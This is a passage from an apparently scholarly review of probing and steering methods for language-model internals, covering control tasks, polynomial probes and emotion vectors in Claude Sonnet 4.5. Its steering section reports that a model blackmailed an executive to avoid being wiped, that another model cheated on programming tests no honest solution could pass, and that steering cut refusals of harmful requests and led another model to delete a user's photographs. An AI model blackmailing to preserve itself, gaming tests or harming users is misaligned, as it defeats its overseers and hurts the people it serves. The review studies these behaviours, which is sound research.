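Pimentel and colleagues objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a random network instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends on both the representation and the probe. Other researchers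 proposed reporting accuracy at several levels of probe complexity, or measuring how compactly a probe describes the labels.

Control tasks remain in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed whether a model could answer correctly from different points in its written reasoning. A probe could do well just by detecting how far the reasoning had got, so the control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

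Controls don't assume that the code has a particular shape, so they can support a nonlinear probe's success on a curve or an onion representation. They can't help when a probe fails, and they don't reveal the code's shape. For Othello-GPT, the comparison with an untrained network correctly suggested that the trained network tracked the board, but it couldn't show that the code was linear.

### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

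*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) offers a principle for choosing which nonlinear probes to allow. A language model computes its output scores at the last layer as Λh, where h is the activation and Λ is a matrix. Replacing h with Mh and Λ with ΛM⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, leaves every score the same. Lee and Kondor proved that, under standard conditions, the final activations of two models with identical scores can differ only by such a linear change of coordinates, plus a shift if the model adds offsets to its scores.

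If two models differ only in their choice of coordinates, a family of probes that can decode a property in one should be able to decode it in the other. Otherwise the result depends on that arbitrary choice. For example, a family that allows only the product x₁x₂ fails this test, because rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the product into (u² − v²)/2, which is outside the family.

Small neural networks pass this test, since their first layer can compensate for the change. Lee and Kondor exclude them with a second requirement, that the probes be weighted sums of a fixed, finite set of functions. The only families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs of coordinates, and so on.

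The table applies this to the small, noise-free examples from earlier sections. A percentage is the share of variance explained, and "yes" means some probe of that degree is always right.

| What the probe has to read | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner or outer of two rings | no | yes | yes |
| Othello colour, from owner and turn | no | yes | yes |
| Weekday circle: the day's number | 66% | 87% | 100% |
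| Weekday circle: Monday, Wednesday or Friday | no | no | yes |
| Onion: middle of three different tokens | no | yes | yes |
| Onion: middle of three tokens, repeats allowed | no | no | yes |

A quadratic score changes sign at most four times around a circle. Separating Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days on the circle takes six changes, so it needs a cubic score. A quadratic score can pick out the middle of three different tokens with coordinates 1, 0.1 and 0.01. For example, −(a − 0.3)², where a is a token's coordinate, is higher at 0.1 than at 1 or 0.01.

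No quadratic probe can identify the middle token in every sequence if tokens can repeat. In A B A, the middle token B has coordinate 0.1 and A has 1.01. In A A B, the middle token A has coordinate 1.1 and B has 0.01. The averaging argument used earlier for linear readouts reduces any quadratic readout to a score of the form pa² + qa, where a is a token's coordinate. The scores of two tokens with coordinates u and v then differ by (u − v)(p(u + v) + q). Both pairs of coordinates add up to 1.11, so the second factor is the same for both sequences. A readout that correctly gives the smaller coordinate the higher score in A B A therefore does the same in A A B, where the middle token has the larger coordinate. Longer sequences probably need still higher degrees.

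To test the simplest case, Lee and Kondor placed an exclusive-or, the pattern behind the Othello colours, in a 64-dimensional space, where linear probes scored 50% and quadratic ones 100%. They also tested subject–verb agreement in three Pythia models. Linear probes first scored the subject and the verb separately for grammatical properties such as number, and a second probe combined the scores to tell whether the two words agreed. Adding one product of two weighted sums to the second probe raised its AUC from 0.73–0.76 to 0.90–0.96. As with Othello, the improvement doesn't imply a nonlinear code, because agreement is a nonlinear combination of properties that linear probes can read separately.

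The principle doesn't determine which degree to choose, so part of the dilemma remains. Probe size also limits the choice. With 4,096 dimensions, a full quadratic probe has about 8.4 million coefficients and a cubic one about 11.5 billion. Even on the 60 scores in the agreement experiment, a full quadratic probe overfitted and did worse than the single product. The argument about coordinates holds exactly only for the last layer. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have other symmetries, which could allow other kinds of probe.

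### When linear probes succeed too easily

Restricting probes to linear ones doesn't rule out false positives either. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a network with random weights computes many different nonlinear functions of its input. With enough of these functions, some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth function of the input. A linear probe can therefore succeed just because the layer is wide, even if the network has learned nothing about the variable.

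They therefore also run the prediction in reverse, from the variables to the activations. If f is the activation and z the list of variables, reverse predictivity is

R²(reverse) = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²,

where E is the average over inputs, and W and μ are the best-fitting weights and offset. This is the share of the activations' total variance that is a linear function of the variables. If the variables account for 2 units of variance out of 10, it is 0.2, even if a probe can read them perfectly.

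Kutluozen et al. tested this in a simulation with two variables. They passed the variables through 256 random cosine functions, then through a small neural network. When the network had random weights and a width of about 100 or more, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, but reverse predictivity was only about 0.2. They then trained networks of width 1,024 to output the variables, with and without a penalty on large weights. The linear probe's R² was 1.000 in both cases, but reverse predictivity was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.78 without it. Reading a variable from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty favours networks in which the variables dominate the activations.

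Results in real vision models were mixed. Linear probes predicted the positions of people and animals in artificial scenes with an R² of 0.88 on DINOv3, against 0.33 on the same network with random weights. Tuning the probe's penalty raised the random network's score to 0.66. Reverse predictivity distinguished the trained network from the random one more clearly, with scores of 0.18 and 0.02. On two standard sets of test images, however, training improved the linear probes' performance but lowered reverse predictivity.

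A low score doesn't refute the linear representation hypothesis, because Kutluozen et al. test the much stricter condition that the chosen variables account for most of the variance in the activations. In a language model that stores thousands of features in superposition, each feature would account for only a tiny share of the variance, even if a single direction represented it perfectly. Kutluozen et al. acknowledge this and recommend also testing whether a probe works under changed conditions.

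They also warn that a variable represented faithfully along a curve gets a low reverse predictivity score. For the noise-free weekday circle, the score is only 0.33 for the day's number from 0 to 6, but 1 for the sine and cosine of the day's angle, which describe the same seven points.

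## The search for lasting emotional states in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and changed the model's behaviour by steering along them. They then looked for a signal that marks a speaker's emotion at every token, even when the speaker isn't showing it. A linear probe for this signal scored well on the researchers' own dialogues but picked out nothing recognisable in ordinary text. They suggested that the model might store a lasting emotional state nonlinearly, or might retrieve it from earlier text only when needed.

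The word "emotion" can mean several things, and each needs separate evidence. A model has the concept of anger if it represents anger when it reads about, for example, an angry customer. Sofroniew and colleagues call such a representation a functional emotion if it also changes the model's behaviour in the way that anger changes a person's. They leave open whether the model feels anything. They searched for a lasting functional state, so their failure to find one is little evidence either way about whether the model has feelings.

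### Emotion vectors from stories

The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 one-paragraph stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotion words and 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. They banned the emotion word and its synonyms in the prompt, so a story about a desperate character had to show desperation through actions, physical sensations and circumstances. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, averaged the results for that emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. The vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so to reduce this they removed from each vector the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral dialogues. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

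On other text, the vectors respond to what a situation means as well as to its wording. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking 1,000 mg of Tylenol and wants help getting more. Changing only the dose, to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers. In those layers, a positive emotion's vector was also strongly active when the user reported feeling that emotion, but close to zero when the user reported not feeling it.

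The vectors are local, meaning they follow the emotion most relevant to the next few words. They mostly reflect the user's emotion during the user's message, and shift as the model's turn begins. Their values at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, correlated with their average over the reply at r = 0.87, compared with 0.59 for values at the end of the user's message. In dialogues, the researchers found one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and a nearly perpendicular set for the emotion of the other speaker. Both sets were much the same whether the speakers were a human and an assistant or two characters called Person 1 and Person 2. The vectors are therefore not specific to the assistant, and they don't continuously represent how any one character feels.

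### Steering with the vectors

To test whether the vectors affect the model's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (r = −0.74). Steering with "blissful" on the descriptions of half the activities raised their scores by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead over another would be chosen about 77% of the time.

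These shifts may partly reflect confusion about the activities. The steering vector was half as long as a typical activation. When the researchers steered with "blissful" at that strength and asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people, it wrote about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud.

The experiments on misbehaviour used much weaker steering. In one scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that the company will wipe it within minutes, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The experiment used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical activation length raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or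 adding "calm" brought it to zero. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the unpleasantness of an emotion doesn't explain these effects alone.

The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As they moved from subtracting the "desperate" representation to adding it, the share of runs in which the model cheated rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one example with added desperation, the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion. An emotion representation can therefore change the model's behavior without being apparent in its writing, which is a practical reason to look for states that the text doesn't reveal.

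### A probe for unexpressed emotion

In people, an emotion usually outlasts the words that express it, so someone who has just had terrible news is still sad while discussing train times. To look for something similar in Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues built dialogues in five conditions, each with a preamble that states a speaker's emotion. In a typical dialogue with a hidden emotion, Cameron is desperate after missing yet another promotion but stays calm in front of a coworker. The researchers collected activations from the turns of the speaker whose emotion was stated. They then trained a logistic regression, a linear probe that gives a probability for each class, to identify which of 15 emotions the speaker had. The table shows the probe's accuracy on the 10% of the data held out from training, where guessing would give 6.7%.

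| What the speaker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Tells a story whose characters feel something else | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

The researchers then ran the probe on a large collection of natural documents. Its activations were very low overall, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe may have overfitted to quirks of the training dialogues.

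The way the researchers built the dialogues supports this caution. In four of the five conditions, a language model that was given the emotion wrote the speaker's words, and it may have revealed the emotion even when instructed to hide it. For the neutral topics, the researchers used existing dialogues and generated only the preamble, so the speaker's words shouldn't have revealed the emotion. Accuracy in that condition was 38.6%, about what a probe would score if it identified the emotion in a third of the dialogues and guessed in the rest.

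Some information about the emotion therefore probably reaches unrelated words. But the preamble had named the emotion, and attention can copy information about a word to later tokens, so this information need not represent a state that the model attributes to the speaker. It may also be present at only some tokens. If the researchers averaged activations over the speaker's turns, as they did in a related experiment, a signal at a few tokens would have been enough to produce this result.

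In that related experiment, a search for hidden emotion instead found what the researchers named emotion deflection vectors. They computed these from dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion and displays another. They chose the name because the hidden anger vector was active when people say "I am not angry" in situations where they might well be, and because, when the researchers steered with the hidden fear vector, a character facing a death threat over a debt replied, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." The anger vector also became active as the model drafted its blackmail email in calm, professional language. Concealed rage seems an unlikely explanation, because steering with the deflection vectors had little effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail, and the researchers would have expected a vector for internal anger to have a larger effect.

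### Explanations for the failure

Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that if the model has a lasting state for each character, it is probably stored "either nonlinearly, or implicitly in the model's key and value vectors". Attention uses keys to select earlier tokens and copies information from their values. If the state is stored in these vectors, the model would look up the emotion when it mattered instead of carrying it from token to token. They also allowed that the model may represent a character's emotion only at the tokens where it is relevant, in which case there would be no lasting signal to find.

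The state could also be linear and the probe could have missed it. Overfitting shows that training found the wrong weights, but better ones may exist. As in the three-concept example from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, a linear probe can fail on new combinations even if every concept has its own direction. The failed search is evidence against each emotion having a strong direction that stays the same across contexts, since training on five such different conditions had a good chance of finding it. It is much weaker evidence against a faint signal, or one whose direction varies with the speaker or situation.

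The check on natural text is also hard to interpret. A probe for unexpressed emotion should respond to passages without emotional wording if earlier text has established how the speaker feels, but a reader can't tell from a short snippet whether earlier text did so.

Even vectors that work can give noisy results on this check, as Hollowell (2026) found in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Hollowell rebuilt the 171 emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, and searched about 47,000 documents for the token that activated each vector most. For 53% of the vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a function word. Most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, and one that ranked high for both came from a combustion engine patent. Overall, though, the vectors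 did pick out emotional passages, and each was clearly more active on its own stories than on ordinary text. The probe for lasting states did neither, so the usual noise alone doesn't explain its failure.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A sharper test would keep the dialogue fixed and change only what comes before it. For example, Maria could lose her job in one preamble and get one in another, both written without any words for feelings. The same conversation about train times would follow, and then a friend would ask Maria how she is. Any difference in the activations during the train conversation must come from the preamble.

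Sofroniew and colleagues ran a small version of this with their ordinary vectors. A user says that things in their marriage have been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes plans for an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the "happy" vector stayed somewhat more active throughout the shared words after "good" than after "hard", and the difference became pronounced at the colon before the reply. This fits the idea that the model mostly retrieves the emotion when it has to respond. The small difference during the shared words could reflect what the party means to a couple in trouble, rather than a lasting emotional state.

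A researcher could look for a linear state in the example with Maria by training a probe on the tokens about trains and testing it on new events, speakers and conversations. Without new events, the test might not reveal that the probe had only learned to detect a recent mention of unemployment. The researcher could also vary which of the two characters has lost a job, to check whether the signal is specific to that character or reflects the general mood of the text.

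Testing for a nonlinear state would require a nonlinear probe on the same data. If the probe succeeded, the researcher would still need a control task and an intervention, because the probe might have identified the event from a trace of the preamble and computed the emotion itself.

A researcher could test the look-up explanation without assuming how the model encodes the emotional state. While the model answers the friend's question, the researcher could replace the keys and values stored for the preamble with those from the other version, and separately do the same for the train conversation. If the model looks back at the event, only the preamble replacement should change Maria's answer. If the train conversation carries the state forward, replacing its keys and values should affect the answer whether the encoding is linear or nonlinear. Finding no effect from that second replacement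 would be much better evidence than a failed probe that the train conversation carries no such state, at least none that influences the answer.

However, the model computes keys and values as weighted sums of the rescaled activations at the same token, so they contain no information that the residual stream lacks at that point. If the model stores Maria's sadness at the tokens where she loses her job and retrieves it later, the representation of sadness could be entirely linear, and the story-based vectors might detect it at those tokens. The search would then have failed because it covered tokens where the model had not stored the sadness, and a nonlinear probe on the same tokens would have failed too.

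Some evidence from Sonnet 4.5 supports this explanation. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 prompts in which two people feel different emotions and a later sentence mentions both people again. When the text returned to one of them, for instance with the word "her", that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. The prompts named the emotions, so the model only had to retrieve a word. With a story like Maria's, it might retrieve a stored emotion or infer the emotion again from the facts. Removing only the emotion directions at the earlier tokens could help to show which it does.

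### Valence and arousal

The linear assumption has worked much better for emotion concepts. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated the person is). On these two scales, emotions form a rough circle called the affective circumplex. The 171 vectors in Sonnet 4.5 have a similar layout. Their first principal component correlates with human ratings of valence at r = 0.81, and their second with ratings of arousal at r = 0.66.

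In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a valence-arousal plane in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. They computed vectors for 27 emotions from labelled texts and used regression to predict each emotion's valence and arousal from several principal components together. In Llama, the predictions correlated with the model's own ratings of the emotions at r = 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. No single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal, so inspecting the components one at a time could have led someone to conclude that the model barely represents arousal.

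A regression with several components can fit 27 points fairly easily, so these correlations probably overstate how well the two directions work. Sun and colleagues also tested the directions on 44,728 English words with human ratings, and the correlations fell to 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the low figure for arousal to the lack of context, since how exciting a word is depends on the situation. The circle is also loose, as the emotions' distances from its centre vary by about a quarter of the average.

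A circular layout of emotions causes little trouble for linear methods because valence and arousal are the coordinates of the plane, as sine and cosine were for the days of the week. Researchers want to know how pleasant or intense an emotion is, not where it falls in a sequence around the circle.

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) tested more directly whether the layout is curved. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, they trained a linear classifier on every pair of emotions and used its accuracy as the distance between them. They then mapped the emotions with two methods. Multidimensional scaling places points so that the straight-line distances between them match the measured distances as closely as possible. Isomap measures distance along chains of neighbouring points, which lets it unroll a curve. They compared the maps by trustworthiness,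 a score of at most 1 for how well a map preserves neighbourhoods. The table shows how much higher Isomap scored.

| Dimensions of the map | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.155 | +0.099 |
| 2 | −0.001 | −0.024 |
| 3 | −0.001 | −0.026 |
| 4 | +0.011 | −0.011 |

Isomap has a clear advantage only when the map has one dimension. Choi and Weber think this is because the emotions form a V, with neutral at the point and arousal rising towards both the pleasant and unpleasant ends. A flat map with two or more dimensions can show a V without unrolling it. Choi and Weber describe the space as "almost Euclidean" and found the same general pattern in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

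This supports using linear methods to study how emotion categories are arranged, but not to study every way a model could encode emotion. The distances came from linear classifiers, and Choi and Weber's alternative measure compares average activations. If a model stored two emotions as concentric rings, both measures would make them look much closer than they are. The test also used text that expresses an emotion, so it didn't test whether an unexpressed emotion lasts.

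Hollowell's replication in Gemma 2 27B used 205,200 new stories, also written by Sonnet 4.5, and followed the original method wherever the researchers had disclosed it. The first component explained 26.7% of the variance, almost the same as in Sonnet 4.5, and correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72. The second correlated with arousal at 0.67, but only in the later layers and with the full set of emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43, which may explain why Sun and colleagues found no single component for arousal. Hollowell therefore doesn't count the arousal axis as replicated. This version of Gemma wasn't trained as an assistant, so much of the geometry can come from learning to predict text.

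### Decoding emotion from word vectors

If the geometry comes from text, a linear probe may succeed on emotions without showing much about the model. Hollowell averaged Gemma's input embeddings over the words of each story, without running any layers. Valence still correlated with human ratings at 0.48, but arousal at only 0.18. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected a simple embedding model to produce a similar layout.

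Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, extended this to GloVe and two other sets of word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. Barenholtz represented each story as the average of its words' vectors, ignoring word order. The original stories weren't available, so the test used 709 stories about 12 emotions, written by another model that was also told not to name the emotion. On new topics, a direction for each emotion separated its stories from the rest with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the set of embeddings. The method picked the right emotion out of 12 for 41 to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% for guessing.

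The ban removes the emotion word but leaves related words in the text. In one of Sonnet 4.5's stories about desperation, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he faces arrest. Barenholtz also built directions from the vectors for the emotion words alone, and these still reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. Decoding an emotion from text that never names it is therefore weak evidence that a model has an abstract concept of that emotion.

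Averaged word vectors can't explain everything the emotion vectors do. The average would barely change if a Tylenol dose rose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg, and it couldn't show which of two people is angry. Barenholtz accepts that this baseline can't test the scenarios with changing quantities or the steering experiments, and considers them the most likely place to find evidence about the model itself.

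Some steering effects may still work by changing word choice. Sun and colleagues found that steering Llama towards higher arousal cut its refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Words typical of refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie in a different part of the valence–arousal plane from words like "sure", so steering may change the odds of these words directly. This explanation fits refusals better than the programming tasks, where cheating doesn't depend on a few particular words. The effects also differed between studies, as higher arousal made Llama more sycophantic, while steering towards "calm" did so in Sonnet 4.5.

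Barenholtz ran the same comparison on a "pain axis" that Tagliabue and colleagues had reported in 25 open models. Word vectors separated sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the models. They were much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), which all the models could do. The models' advantage suggests that they represent the concept of pain more richly, but the test uses descriptions of painful situations, so it can't show that a model is in pain.

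Applying the word-vector baseline to the speaker's turns in the five conditions would show how much of the 71 to 83% accuracy came from vocabulary. The baseline should do no better than chance on the neutral dialogues. If it did better, the 38.6% would no longer be evidence that the model carries any trace of the emotion beyond the preamble.

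## Probing what models represent about themselves

A language model can sometimes predict its own behaviour better than a probe that reads its activations. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, tried to predict which ingredients a model would leave out of its recipes. The best linear probe was right 81.6% of the time, the best nonlinear probe 83.8%, and the model's own answers about what it would cook with 87.8%. The gap between the probes and the model's answers is weak evidence for a nonlinear code, because ordinary limits of the experiment could explain it.

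### Recipes with banned ingredients

Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. One version imitated recipes from which a program had removed these ingredients, and another received a reward for leaving them out. The share of dishes for which the model avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when Agarwal asked the trained models to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use and they would avoid, they named an average of 0.16 and 0.07 of the five, compared with 0.48 for the untrained model.

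To find out whether the activations held more information, Agarwal read them at the last token of the recipe prompt, before the model had written anything. Agarwal trained the probes on 900 dishes to predict which of the five ingredients the model's recipe would omit, then tested them on 100 other dishes. The table shows the probes' accuracy at each layer.

| Probe | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
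|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 77.4% | 79.4% | 81.6% | 68.4% |
| Nonlinear | 77.4% | 82.6% | 83.8% | 78.4% |

These figures need a baseline, because the model's recipes nearly always left out cream but usually included garlic. A predictor that ignores the activations and predicts each ingredient's usual outcome is right 77.4% of the time. The best probe beat this baseline by 6.4 points and beat the model's own answers by 10.4 points. A cruder baseline that predicts the same outcome for all five ingredients scores 65.0%, which would have made the probe's gain look about three times as large.

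Of the 500 test predictions, the model's answers were correct on 20 more than the best probe, and the best nonlinear probe was correct on 11 more than the best linear one. Agarwal trained each probe only once, and differences this small could change in a second run.

### Why the probes may have fallen short

The linear probe had 4,096 weights per ingredient and only 900 dishes to learn from, so it could fit the training data perfectly by memorising chance patterns. Its 68.4% score at layer 32 suggests that it did. A linear probe with all its weights at zero can still match the 77.4% baseline, so the lower score means that training found bad weights. The score doesn't show that the last layer stores the information nonlinearly. Training the probes on 300, 600 and 900 dishes would show whether their accuracy was still rising.

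Agarwal also probed only four layers and one token. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, show that the choice of token can matter a lot. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with the model's own answer, then asked how confident it was. Linear probes predicted the stated confidence with an R² of about 0.75 at the line break just after the answer, but only about 0.2 at the colon just before it. The end of Agarwal's recipe prompt corresponds to that colon, since the model has not yet produced what the probe is meant to predict.

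Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model works out its confidence only when asked. They swapped the activations at the line break in high-confidence questions with those in low-confidence questions, and the stated confidence moved towards that of the question the activations came from. Stopping the final token from attending to the question and answer had no more effect than a control. The model had therefore stored an assessment of its answer before the request for a rating appeared, and a linear probe could read much of it.

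The recipe task may work differently. To list the ingredients it would use, a model has to make many of the same choices as when it writes the recipe. It can recall the dish, choose one ingredient, and take that choice into account when choosing the next. The probe had only a single activation from before the model began the list. If the model had not yet decided whether to use sugar, no probe at that token could have read the decision. Agarwal didn't test this explanation. A probe at the end of the self-report question would be a fairer comparison.

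It is also unclear how far the probes measured the trained constraint. A Scandinavian salmon dish has no soy sauce even without a ban, so a probe could succeed by recognising the cuisine. As Agarwal notes, nearly all the gain came from soy sauce and sugar, whose use varies most between dishes. The probed model omitted garlic from only 19% of its recipes, so it can't have avoided all five ingredients in more than 19%. The successfully trained models did so in about 90%, and Agarwal doesn't say which version was probed. The comparison between probes and self-report is still valid, since both predicted the same recipes, but it may concern the model's ordinary cooking habits rather than the trained constraint.

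### Injecting a state and asking about it

Agarwal's model reported more than the probes could read. When researchers inject a state into the activations themselves, the opposite often happens.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey told models that "thoughts" might be added to their activations, then added the vector for a concept on some trials. The models sometimes noticed and named the concept before it could have influenced their written answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a similar ability in open models, with no false alarms. In these models, some features promote the answer "no" by default, and other features suppress them when the activations are disturbed in any of many directions. Identifying the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers,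 so a model may notice that a vector was added without being able to name the concept.

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tried this with the pain direction that Tagliabue and colleagues had found. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, and the Qwen models were tested with and without added weights that make them less inclined to deny having feelings. Ferrara added the direction while a model read one of 120 neutral tasks and wrote its answer. In a new turn, Ferrara then asked the model whether anything had changed and gave it five options: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing.

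Steering also changes the answer's wording, which could reveal the injected emotion. Ferrara therefore asked the same question with the same altered text but without the vector. Other controls used either no injection or random directions scaled to disrupt the output as much as the pain direction did.

The smaller models named pain in 4 of 4,320 trials. All four came from one 120-trial condition, in which the altered text alone produced three such reports. The 32-billion-parameter model named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Yet a linear probe at the last token before the report distinguished injected pain from injected sadness with 98 to 100% accuracy, compared with 58 to 77% from the altered text alone.

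Asking the models while the vector was still active made little difference. At roughly the strength used in the original pain study, they named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At a much higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of trials, but it also named pain in 38.3% of trials when judging the tone of a neutral passage by someone else. Steering had evidently biased its judgements about emotion in general, including those about itself.

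Ferrara then trained a small set of extra weights to report the injected state. The text was identical in every condition, so the answer could come only from the activations. On new tasks, the trained models identified the injected emotion every time, which shows that the information was available when they produced the report. But when Ferrara trained them on six directions and tested five others, accuracy was zero for Llama and at most 6% for Qwen, which labeled sadness "pain" in every trial. This suggests that training taught the models to label particular directions rather than revealing a general ability to describe their internal states.

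The injection also changed behaviour. Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between a button that deleted the user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp. It never deleted the photographs without steering, but did so in 80% of trials with the pain direction, 29% with the sadness direction and 22.5% with a random direction of the same length. The effect was less specific to pain when the other button did nothing, as the pain and sadness directions each led to deletion in about 56% of trials.

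### Choices between two zones

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) removed the influence of altered text more completely. Without steering, a model visits two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each and writes a few sentences about every visit. The researchers then feed the finished transcript back through the model and add a vector for positive or negative valence only during the turns about one zone. Finally, they turn steering off and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in.

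The text is the same in every condition, so any change in the model's preference must come from the keys and values it stored during the steered turns. In five of seven models, more positive steering made the steered zone more attractive. The other two, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, showed no robust effect on this question. When the researchers combined this question with one about which zone to avoid, the valence vector had a larger effect than the strongest of 24 random directions in all seven models. Models can therefore act on emotional information stored at earlier tokens, which is where Sofroniew and colleagues suggested Claude Sonnet 4.5 might keep a lasting emotional state.

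Berg and Kaiser also gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment" to its activations. The model used it on about 35% of turns under the strongest negative steering, about 7% under random steering and 4 to 5% under positive steering. In one transcript, it called the tool in the same turn in which it wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. In this experiment the model could see text it had written under steering, so it may have been reacting to the gloomy tone of that text.

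The preference for a zone need not involve a representation of the model's own state. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits so that a person called Maya made them, and steered the passages about her. In the three models tested, the effect on the model's own choice was 0.99 to 1.08 times as large as with the original visits. Steering also changed the model's predictions for someone who had never visited either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the valence mainly becomes a property of the zone, and say it is unknown whether any valence representation belongs exclusively to the model.

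### Whether injected states resemble natural ones

All these experiments add a vector that the researchers chose. If a model's own states are curved or coded by magnitude, this vector may not reproduce them, and the model could fail to report the injection for that reason.

Suppose a model stores the intensity of a state on a half-circle, with none at (1, 0), moderate at (0, 1) and severe at (−1, 0). The usual steering vector, from none to severe, is (−2, 0). Adding half of it to "none" gives (0, 0), which is equally far from every point on the half-circle and so doesn't represent moderate or any other intensity. Straight paths between weekdays similarly cross regions that ordinary text rarely reaches. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes the general geometry, in which linear concepts lie in the plane that touches the surface of activations at a point, while nonlinear components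 extend out of that plane.

The magnitude of an injection could cause a different mistake. If a model used one scale for its own state and another for a character's, it would attribute an injection at the wrong scale to the character. Ferrara tried four strengths, and none reliably produced reports of pain, which is some evidence against this. But the weakest was 30% of the length of a typical activation, while Sofroniew and colleagues sharply changed Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate with only 5%.

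The half-circle and the code for whose state it is are hypothetical examples, but there is direct evidence for the broader worry. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention, including ones along a single difference of averages, move activations outside their natural distribution. This can be avoided in some cases. Kumaran and colleagues found that the shifts from their own interventions stayed within the natural variation between trials.

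The main reply is that the injected states remain decodable and change behaviour. This rules out that the models failed to report pain because the injection had faded or had no effect. But it doesn't show that the injected state is natural, because a probe should find a large vector that the researchers added, and an artificial disturbance can also change choices, as the random directions did.

The pain direction's response to ordinary text is better evidence. Ferrara measured how far descriptions of pain moved activations along this direction, relative to matched control sentences. First-person descriptions moved them about twice as far as the same descriptions in the third person. Activations on ordinary text therefore vary along the direction, depending on whose pain the text describes. The sentences were still descriptions, so the result doesn't show that the model represents pain of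 its own.

Studying ordinary text avoids artificial injection, but vocabulary can again confound the results. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B a game in which certain choices brought a described pain or pleasure. Linear probes perfectly distinguished pain from pleasure, starting in the first layers. But the prompts contained the words "pain" and "pleasure", the researchers scored the probes on the same prompts used to fit them, and a baseline that only counted words also did well.

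The researchers made the injected state linear, and linear probes detected it, so a model's failure to report the state is not a failure of the probes. The experiments show that the lack of a report is weak evidence that a state is absent. They do not show how models encode states that arise on their own.

### Classifiers for beliefs about sentience

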